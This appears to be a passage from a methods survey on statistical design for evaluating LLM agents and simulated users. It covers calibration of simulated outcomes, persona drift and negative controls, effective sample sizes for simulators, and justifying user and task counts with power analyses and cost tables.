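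*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) calibrates the simulation on human responses to both versions. It treats the simulated outcome as a surrogate, like a blood test that stands in for survival in a drug trial, and fits a model that predicts the human outcome from the simulated outcome and the user's characteristics. On an archive of tests from the website Upworthy, the raw simulation recovered 39% of the human effect, and calibration removed the shortfall. Because this simulation underestimated effects and Hut and Masoero's overestimated them, a team cannot apply one standard correction.

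The method relies on two assumptions:

- Surrogacy: once the simulated outcome and the user's characteristics are known, the version a person saw gives no further information about their response.
- Comparability: the relationship between simulated and human outcomes is the same in the new test as in the data used for calibration.

Researchers can partly check surrogacy by calibrating on some of the human data and predicting the rest. If the average prediction error under either condition differs significantly from zero, the assumption is false. Passing this check on old treatments does not show that the assumption holds for a new one, and simulation would save the most on new treatments. Persson and colleagues call testing on language models "correct only by assumption", unlike testing on people, which is correct by design.

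Their analysis also gives a reason to repeat runs that does not apply to ordinary averages. Run noise in the simulated outcome weakens its apparent relationship with the human outcome, so a calibration based on single runs gives effects that are too small. With a linear calibration, the estimate is the true effect multiplied by:

signal variance / (signal variance + run noise/K)

K is the number of runs averaged for each user and condition, and the signal variance is the variance of the simulator's expected outcome among users with the same characteristics. If the signal variance and the run noise are equal, one run per user recovers half of the effect and ten runs recover 91%. In a deliberately noisy simulation with a true effect of 0.30, Persson and colleagues got an average estimate of about 0.02 with one run and 0.28 with 200. Adding users instead of runs would have made the estimate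 more precise but left it near 0.02.

### When the treatment changes the user

Pairing also assumes that the simulated user is the same person in both conditions. Lin, Yun and colleagues argue in *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) that this is often false. A short description such as "a 30-year-old man" fits millions of people, and the language model infers his other traits from the rest of the conversation, including the treatment.

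Lin and colleagues give the example of testing two health coaches, one that discusses exercise in technical terms and one that uses general terms. The model simulating the user may respond to the first as a serious athlete and to the second as someone who rarely exercises. If the second persona reports higher satisfaction, the second coach may be better, or the model may have switched to a person who is easier to please. They call this switch user drift. It cannot happen with a real person, whose background is fixed before the conversation begins.

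The bias has a simple form:

measured effect = true effect + difference caused by the change of user

Suppose that memory raises each user's score by 0.05 in the running example, but conversations with memory also lead the model to play loyal customers, who score 0.03 higher regardless of memory. The paired estimate of memory's effect will be 0.08. Subtracting one score from the other removes only the effects of characteristics that the two personas share, and these personas differ in loyalty. Drift is therefore a form of approximation error, and adding personas does not reduce it.

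To detect drift, Lin and colleagues use negative controls, which are questions whose answers the treatment should not change. After the treatment, they ask the persona questions such as its race, citizenship or political party, and compare the answers across conditions. They measure the difference by the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares giving each answer. If 50% of answers are Democrat, 30% Republican and 20% independent in one condition, and 35%, 45% and 20% in the other, the distance is (0.15 + 0.15 + 0)/2 = 0.15.

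The study tested six language models in three settings. In a survey, personas read a statement for or against making border security a priority and then gave their view. In the other two settings, personas talked to an assistant that spoke well or badly of a particular book or film, and then rated how likely they were to read or watch it. Most models simulated 100 personas, specified only by age and sex, with 30 runs per persona in each condition.

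Before any correction, most models' answers to the control questions differed substantially between conditions. In the film test, the two models that Lin and colleagues expected to be worst at inferring a person from context drifted very little. The researchers suggest that more capable models may drift more because they are better at making a persona consistent with the conversation, so using a stronger model will not necessarily solve the problem.

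The distance needs a baseline because two random samples usually differ by chance. If a persona reports a trait half of the time, the average distance without drift is about 0.10 with 30 runs per condition and about 0.25 with five. A team can measure this baseline by comparing two batches of runs from the same condition.

The choice of questions also matters. Race and citizenship are safe controls, but the survey test also used opinions on topics such as terrorism and gun violence, which a statement about border security might change in real people too. In the book test, some models showed little drift on demographic questions even though their estimated effects kept changing as the personas became more detailed, so a small distance on a few questions is weak evidence that the user stayed the same.

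The remedy is to specify more of the persona in advance. After each round, Lin and colleagues ask the personas about further characteristics. For each persona, they pick one set of answers at random from all its runs across both conditions and add it to the description. They then repeat the experiment with the same longer description in both conditions, adding two characteristics at a time until the distance is small enough.

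In the survey, the distance fell overall across the rounds, although for several models it first rose when region, income, education and marital status were added to the description. Adding religion and questions closely related to the topic reduced the distance more. For the recommendation assistants, results improved clearly for many models but hardly at all for GPT-OSS-20B. The estimated effects changed in the early rounds and then settled, which suggests that drift had distorted the first estimates.

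The distance may fall partly because a more detailed persona probably answers more consistently, which lowers the distance expected by chance. The procedure is also expensive, since each round repeats the whole experiment (6,000 runs for 100 personas), and the added details may make the personas less representative of the population. A team that builds personas from real customers' histories fixes more of each person's details from the start, but it should still run the negative controls. The problem does not arise when an agent ranks items for a logged user and a script checks its answer, because no model plays the user.

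### How many people a simulator is worth

Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, use a simulator's approximation error to choose how many simulated answers to use. They want a confidence interval built from those answers to contain the human average at the stated rate. An interval from very few answers is too wide to be useful, while one from thousands narrows around the simulator's average and misses the human one. In their illustration, 40% of people would say yes but the simulator says yes 60% of the time, and intervals based on 18 or more simulated answers miss the true value.

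The method chooses the number of answers using similar questions that people have already answered:

1. Simulate many answers to each of these calibration questions.
2. For each possible number of answers k, compute an interval for every question from its first k simulated answers, using twice the usual variance.
3. Count how many of the intervals miss the human average.
4. Choose the largest k for which the share of misses is at most 2.5%, at that k and at every smaller one.

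This gives a 95% interval for a new question of the same kind. The limit is 2.5% instead of 5% because the human averages are themselves estimates. Doubling the variance is necessary because an ordinary interval centred on a biased average has less than 95% coverage at any sample size.

Their main result is that this works for any language model, however poor, because a worse model simply gets a smaller k and a wider interval. With m calibration questions, coverage is at least about 95% minus √(2/m). Half of k, which undoes the doubled variance, is the effective human sample size. For yes-or-no questions, it is approximately:

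1.96² × s × (1 − s)/gap²

Here s is the simulator's share of yes answers, and the gap is the difference between that share and the human share on a question where the simulator does worse than on about 95% of the others. The simulator is worth the number of people a survey would need for its margin of error to equal that gap. If s is 60%, the simulator is worth about 23 people when the gap is 20 percentage points and about 92 when it is 10 points.

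Huang and colleagues tested eight models released between 2022 and 2025. On 385 opinion questions, the best model, GPT-4o, was about as informative as a survey of 58 people. On 412 school mathematics questions, where the models had to predict how many pupils would answer correctly, no model was more informative than a survey of around 20 people. For a yes-or-no question, the margin of error is up to 13 percentage points with 58 people and up to 22 with 20. Newer models may do better, but a team would have to measure that for its own kind of question.

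These numbers apply to averages, not to differences between two conditions. If a simulator overestimates by the same amount with memory on and off, the error cancels in the comparison, and the simulator is more useful than its score on averages suggests. If the treatment causes drift, the simulator may be less useful. The general version of the method can handle differences, but the calibration questions then have to be past experiments. With 67 experiments, as in Hut and Masoero's collection, the guaranteed coverage of a nominal 95% interval drops by √(2/67) ≈ 0.17, to about 78%.

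### Rules for abandoning a simulation

Yang (2026), in *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data*, proposes a fixed procedure for deciding whether to simulate. The researcher first collects at least 500 pairs of human and simulated responses, then calculates the number of simulated responses per condition:

N(simulated) = N(human) × λ / (1 − (|b| + d × D)/Δ)²

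- N(human) is the number of people per condition that an ordinary study would need.
- λ is the variance of the simulated responses divided by that of the human ones.
- b is the simulator's average bias.
- d is the rate at which prompts fail to identify the intended condition, and D is the largest difference between condition averages.
- Δ is the effect to detect.

In one of Yang's examples, a study that needs 1,000 people per condition needs 1,623 simulated responses instead. The researcher should abandon the simulation if the bias is at least as large as the effect, if λ is above 10, or if d is above 5%. Otherwise, the simulated effect must still pass an equivalence test against human data.

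Stopping when the bias is large is sensible, but the formula should use the difference between the two conditions' biases instead of their average. In the running example, suppose the simulator scores every condition 0.03 too high. The error cancels when the team compares conditions, yet the formula multiplies the between-subject sample by 6.25, from 314 to about 1,960 per condition. Now suppose the simulator scores 0.03 too high with memory and 0.03 too low without it. The average bias is zero, so the formula adds no responses, but the simulated effect will be 0.11 instead of 0.05. Even with this correction to the formula, a larger sample can only restore power and won't reduce the bias in the estimate.

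The equivalence test is the strongest safeguard in the procedure, but it needs far more human data than Yang's examples suggest. In one example, Yang compares 123 simulated responses with 100 human responses per condition and reports that the effects are equivalent within 0.02 (p < 0.01). By Yang's formula, the standard error of that comparison is about 0.039, so the p-value could not be below 0.3 even if the two observed effects were identical.

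With the variance in that example, passing the test 80% of the time would take about 1,700 people per condition, even with unlimited simulated responses and identical true effects. Measuring the human effect of 0.06 directly would take about 175 per condition. Validating a simulator this strictly is therefore worthwhile only if the team can reuse it in many later tests. Each of those tests depends on the simulator's errors staying the same when the treatment changes.

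## Published practice: how researchers justify the number of users

Published evaluations often give the number of users as a bare figure or with a reason of a few words. Lakens (2022), in *Sample Size Justification*, sorts such reasons into six kinds. Applied to the running example's 2×2 test, with one run per cell, they look like this:

| Kind | What determines the number | In the running example |
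|---|---|---|
| Whole population | Everyone the conclusion is about | All 40 clients, if the assistant serves only them |
| Resources | Money, time or available people | 50 users, because the budget is $60 |
| Precision | A chosen width for the confidence interval | 86 users, for a 95% interval of ±0.03 around memory's main effect |
| Power | The smallest effect the test should detect | 63 users, for an effect of 0.05 |
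| Heuristic | A rule of thumb or an earlier study | 100 users, because a well-known paper used 100 |
| None | Nothing in particular | 100 users |

A study can have several of these reasons for its sample size, and limited resources are nearly always a factor. The sample's ability to answer the research question matters more than the reason for its size. A study sized by a careless power analysis can be less informative than one sized by a sensible budget.

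Planning for precision and planning for power give different numbers of users, even when the goals sound alike. A 95% interval of ±0.05 takes 31 users, but a test with 31 users has only 50% power to detect an effect of 0.05. An updated online version of *Sample Size Justification* notes that no literature helps researchers choose an interval width. It also repeats an argument by the psychologist Richard Morey that most people who plan for precision want to tell one effect size from another, which calls for a power analysis.

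The same text uses the term "minimal statistically detectable effect", which is easy to confuse with the minimum detectable effect (MDE). It means the smallest observed difference that would be significant, which is 1.96 standard errors in a large sample. The MDE is larger, at 2.80 standard errors. With 63 users in the running example, the minimal statistically detectable effect is 0.035 and the MDE is 0.050.

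### A hundred users

*AgentCF* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2023) is a recommender in which language models play both the users and the items, each with a written memory. When a simulated user picks an item that the real person did not choose, the model revises both memories. The full datasets had 93,653 buyers of CDs and 86,530 buyers of office products, but Zhang, Hou and colleagues sampled only 100 users for each of four test sets because of "expensive API calls".

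Lakens recommends that researchers who give a resource justification like this one also report how large a difference must be to reach significance, how wide the confidence interval will be, and which effects the design can detect. A reader can estimate the detectable effect for *AgentCF*. On one set of CD buyers, the system ranked the right item first out of ten for 20.7% of users, compared with 17.7% when items had no revised memories. With right-or-wrong scores and an assumed within-user correlation ρ of 0.5, the minimum detectable effect (MDE) for 100 users is about 11 percentage points. Detecting a three-point difference would take about 1,350 users. Zhang, Hou and colleagues averaged results over three repetitions, which lowers both figures somewhat.

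Users in this system are also not independent, because an item's memory records what earlier users liked about it and passes that on to later users. One unusual user can therefore affect the scores of many others. Adding users to the same network changes the system being tested as well as the precision of the result. A stricter test would build several separate networks and compare their averages.

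*AgentCF++* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) extended *AgentCF* to people who buy several kinds of product. It sampled 100 users "following AgentCF" to keep fees low, which combines a resource justification with a heuristic. According to Lakens, copying an earlier sample size is valid only if the earlier justification still applies. It probably did not apply here, because an improvement on *AgentCF* is likely to be smaller than the effects *AgentCF* was built to show.

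On the first of five datasets, the average reciprocal rank (1 divided by the position of the right item) rose from 0.328 to 0.354. If the system ranked ten items at random, this score would have a standard deviation of 0.26. Assuming that standard deviation, a ρ of 0.5 and one test item per user, the MDE with 100 users is about 0.07, and detecting the observed gain would take about 850 users. Liu, Gu and colleagues averaged five runs and report gains on all five datasets, which is stronger evidence than any single result. But the datasets combine the same four product categories, so they may share users, and the five results are not independent.

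Researchers can follow a rule of thumb for years without knowing where it came from. Lakens recalls that psychologists in 2005 commonly tested 15 people per condition and assumed that someone had justified the number. Later, three researchers advised using more than 50 people per condition unless the effect was large, and others began citing this advice to justify stopping at 50. Agent researchers could misuse the figure of 100 users in the same way, or 500 now that a sample of that size has passed a check on film and book ratings.

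Two further studies used 100 users and gave no reason for that number when describing their sampling. *AgentRecommender* (Sato, 2026) tested an agent that explores a shop's recommendations on a user's behalf and assembles a more varied list. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (Bonin, Heuillet and Durand, 2025) had language models choose between lists from six recommenders on behalf of logged users. Six recommenders form 15 pairs, and the models judged each pair in both orders with six votes per order, which required 180 model calls per user and 18,000 per experimental condition.

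In this second study, Bonin and colleagues checked whether the models ranked the recommenders in the same order as a score calculated from users' logs. With only six recommenders, none of the rank correlations was significant, and more users would hardly have helped because the recommender was the unit of analysis. They then trained each recommender in five configurations to get 30 candidates, and some correlations reached significance (p = 0.010 and 0.020). But configurations of the same recommender probably resemble each other, so these 30 candidates provide less information than 30 unrelated systems would.

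### Do fees justify small samples?

Whether cost justifies testing 100 users depends on the agent. The table gives the approximate cost of one condition, excluding set-up and grading. The first two rows are based on a price of $0.001 per short model call, which is close to what a memory query and a customer-support session cost in studies described earlier.

| Evaluation | Cost per user | 100 users | 1,000 users |
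|---|---|---|---|
| Sato: nine short calls | $0.009 | $0.90 | $9 |
| Zhang, Hou and colleagues: perhaps 30 short calls | $0.03 | $3 | $30 |
| One persuasion conversation with a simulated user | $0.11 to $0.20 | $11 to $20 | $110 to $200 |
| One average run on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard | $1.84 | $184 | $1,840 |

For a recommender that needs only a few short calls, fees are now a weak reason to stop at 100 users. Testing 1,350 users, enough to detect the three-point difference in *AgentCF*, would cost about $40 per condition. A full paper with four datasets and six versions of the system would cost close to $1,000, though models of similar quality were more expensive in 2023.

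Cost is a much better reason to limit the number of users when agents work through long tasks. Comparing two conditions with 1,000 users would cost nearly $3,700 at the leaderboard's average price, and several times more with an expensive model. Set-up can also be the largest expense. At $12 per user, the price of the most elaborate memory described earlier, building memories for 1,000 users would cost $12,000 before the first run.

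Besides money, a shortage of eligible people or of time can limit the number of users, and more model calls cannot make up for either. In *Less is More*, only 189 shoppers had long enough histories to qualify. Live participants take time to recruit and follow, and the diary chats in *MemUse* ran for four months.

### Twenty tasks in a study of 260 configurations

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four ways of organizing a team of agents, using up to nine language models on six benchmarks. Tasks take the place of users in this study. It used 100 tasks from each of three benchmarks (web browsing, workplace software and planning), all 50 from a finance benchmark, and 20 each from SWE-bench Verified (software repair) and Terminal-Bench (command-line work).

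Kim and colleagues write that these numbers balance "computational cost with statistical significance". This justification also needs an effect size, because 20 tasks are enough to detect a very large difference but far too few to detect a small one. The table gives the MDE for comparing two designs with one model, assuming that each design solves about half of the tasks and that ρ is 0.5.

| Tasks | MDE (percentage points) |
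|---|---|
| 20 | 31 |
| 50 | 20 |
| 100 | 14 |
| 500 (all of SWE-bench Verified) | 6 |

Even 31 points is optimistic for 20 tasks, because it relies on the normal approximation. In an exact test, the smallest observed difference that can be significant is 30 points, which requires six tasks to favour one design and none to favour the other.

In the April 2026 version of the paper, Kim and colleagues state that individual comparisons with 20 tasks are underpowered, and they base their conclusions on results pooled over models and benchmarks. On the two small benchmarks, the 95% intervals are about ±20 points for each combination of model and design. For example, GPT-5 working alone solved 30% of the Terminal-Bench tasks (interval 10% to 50%), and in one kind of team it solved 50% (30% to 70%).

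Pooling eight models' results on the same 20 tasks lowers the MDE for the average difference between two designs from 31 points to 11 if those results are unrelated. They are probably related, because a task that suits a team of one model's agents may well suit a team of another's. If the models' differences on a task correlate at 0.1, the MDE is 14 points. Testing four models on 40 tasks each would take the same number of runs and lower the MDE to about 13.

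The study's largest effects are well beyond these limits. On the finance benchmark, the average success rate rose from 34.9% with one agent to 63.1% with a team under a central coordinator. On the planning benchmark, it fell from 56.8% to between 17.0% and 34.6%, depending on the type of team. The small effects are much less certain. The 9.2% relative gain in web browsing is an increase of only 2.9 points, from 31.8% to 34.7%, which is below the pooled MDE of about 5 to 6 points for 100 tasks and nine models.

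Kim and colleagues also fitted one regression to all 260 configurations, each a combination of model, design and benchmark. Their main conclusion is that adding agents helps less once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. The regression represents this with an interaction between the single agent's score and the number of agents. The interaction's p-value is 0.004 if the 260 configurations count as independent, but 0.105 with standard errors that account for there being only six benchmarks. Correcting the 0.004 for 19 tests raises it to 0.084.

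The paper nevertheless describes the conclusion as confirmed by both checks. The coefficient that passes them is for the single agent's score, and it mainly shows that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for a team. The regression therefore suggests the 45% rule but does not confirm it.

Kim and colleagues also report that the rule held in 94% of 16 combinations of model and benchmark (p < 0.001). The published scores match this figure (15 of 16) if the rule is that the best of the four teams beats the single agent when the single agent scores below 45%, and not otherwise. The single agent scored below 45% in nine combinations, where the rule is easy to satisfy because, even if all five designs were equally good, the best of four would beat the fifth about 80% of the time, ignoring ties. The other seven combinations are more informative, and the rule held in six of them. But they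 calculated the p-value as if all 16 combinations were independent, although the models attempted the same two sets of 20 tasks.

Cost was a serious constraint. Running 40 configurations on 20 software issues each takes 800 runs, or about $1,500 at the leaderboard's average price. Using 100 issues would have cost about $7,400 and lowered the MDE for a single model to 14 points, and using all 500 would have cost about $37,000. The study used the first 20 of Terminal-Bench's 86 tasks. A random sample of 20 would have represented the benchmark more reliably at no extra cost.

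### When a small sample is enough

Large effects can be detected with few users. In Sato's test on films, users wanted five older and five newer titles in a list of ten. The shop's own recommender never produced such a list, while the agent did for 68% of users. Ten users would be enough to detect a difference of that size with 80% power, even with an exact test. When users wanted a balance of cheap and expensive products, success rose from 16% to 64%, and about 13 users would be enough.

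A hundred users are still too few for some of the finer questions in that study. Sato varied the number of extra pages the agent could open and concluded that success on the price test levelled off at around 60%. A success rate of 64% among 100 users has a 95% interval of about ±9 points, so the rate could still be rising slowly. The paper reports this result as 0.64 ± 0.48, where 0.48 is the standard deviation across users. The standard deviation of right-or-wrong scores can be calculated from the average, so it adds no information. The standard error, 0.048, would have shown how precise the estimate is.

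A small sample can also improve a decision that someone has to make anyway. Lakens compares this with a coin flip, which is right half the time. In the running example, suppose the team must choose today between memory on and memory off, and memory truly helps by 0.05. If the team picks the version with the higher average in a paired test, it has a 71% chance of being right with five users and a 79% chance with ten. Ten users cost $10. The team should present the result as a best guess, since a test with so few users will rarely be statistically significant.

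Small studies can also contribute to a later meta-analysis. Five teams that each test 25 users collect almost as much information in total as one team that tests 126. This works only if the teams measure the same thing, publish their results whatever the outcome, and make their data easy to find. Lakens advises researchers to consider how likely a meta-analysis is before relying on this argument.

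Pilots are useful for purposes such as finding faults and estimating variances. A fault that affects one user in ten has a 96% chance of appearing at least once among 30 users. But pilots estimate the size of an effect imprecisely. With 20 users in the running example's paired test, the estimated effect of memory could easily be anywhere from −0.04 to 0.14. A team that planned for an observed effect of 0.14 would test only 16 users, while one that planned for 0.02 would test 785.

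The problem gets worse if researchers continue only when the pilot suggests an affordable study. They then continue mainly after pilots that overestimated the effect, so their main studies have less power than planned. Lakens therefore prefers to plan for the smallest effect that would matter, which does not depend on the pilot's result.

### A full justification for the running example

The running example's target of 0.05 needs a reason. One possibility is that both features make the assistant slower and more expensive, and the team would not release either for a smaller gain. The next choice is the number of runs per cell:

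| Runs per cell | Users, if responses differ by cell | Cost | Users, if responses are stable | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | $76 | 76 | $91 |
| 2 | 38 | $61 | 51 | $82 |
| 3 | 30 | $60 | 42 | $84 |
| 4 | 26 | $62 | 38 | $91 |

The team does not know whether responses are the same with planning on and off. Three runs per cell are cheapest if responses differ and cost only $2 more than the minimum if they don't, so the team chooses three runs and starts from the larger number, 42 users.

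Detecting an interaction of 0.05 with three runs per cell would take a bigger study, with 118 users ($236) if responses differ by cell or 67 users ($134) if they are stable. The team would have to plan for 118 users if the release decision depended on the interaction, but here it treats the interaction as exploratory.

Some adjustments raise the number from 42:

- **Two tests.** The team will announce an effect of either feature, so it applies the Bonferroni correction and tests each at the 2.5% level. This takes 51 users.
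- **Small-sample correction.** Using the t distribution adds about three users, for a total of 54.
- **The possibility of no effect.** Showing that a feature changes scores by less than 0.05 takes about 48 users, without a correction for testing two features. The sample of 54 covers this too.

These figures depend on variances that the team has assumed. The first 30 users can serve as a pilot, at a cost of $60. For each user, the team averages the three runs in each cell and calculates the memory contrast and the planning contrast. It then calculates the variance of each contrast across users and puts the larger one into the sample-size formula. This variance already reflects how stable the responses are. If the team looks only at the variances, not at the average effects, it can keep the 30 users in the final analysis.

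A variance estimate from 30 users has a standard error of about 26% of the true variance. To have an 80% chance of planning a large enough study, the team can multiply the estimate by 1.29. If the pilot estimate equaled the assumed variance, this would raise the planned number of users from 54 to 68 and the cost from $108 to $136.

Before the test, the team could publish a justification like this:

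> The initial plan is to test 54 customers, drawn at random from everyone who used the assistant last month. Each goes through all four combinations of memory and planning three times, always from the same saved starting state, for 648 runs costing $108 in total. A gain of 0.05 is the smallest that would justify releasing either feature. If customers' contrasts have a variance of 0.0133, two t tests on them, each at the 2.5% level, have 80% power to detect a gain of 0.05, 90% for 0.057 and 95% for 0.063. After 30 customers, the team will estimate the variance without looking at the average effects, multiply it by 1.29, and adjust the sample once, to between 54 and 100 customers. The interaction is exploratory, because its minimum detectable effect with 54 customers is between 0.06 and 0.07.

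Lakens also recommends sharing the code for the power analysis so that others can reproduce it. After the test, the team should report each effect with its confidence interval, the number of failed runs and how it scored them, and the actual cost per user and per run. If the team also published every user's scores for every run, other teams could calculate ρ, the run noise and the user-by-condition variance when planning their own tests.

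A team with only $60 can justify its number of users just as honestly. That budget pays for 30 users with three runs per cell. If responses are stable, each main effect has a minimum detectable effect of about 0.061 at the 5% level and a 95% interval of about ±0.043. The team should say that it chose the number of users to fit its budget and that the test could easily miss a gain of 0.05. It should base its conclusions on the estimates and their intervals rather than on statistical significance.
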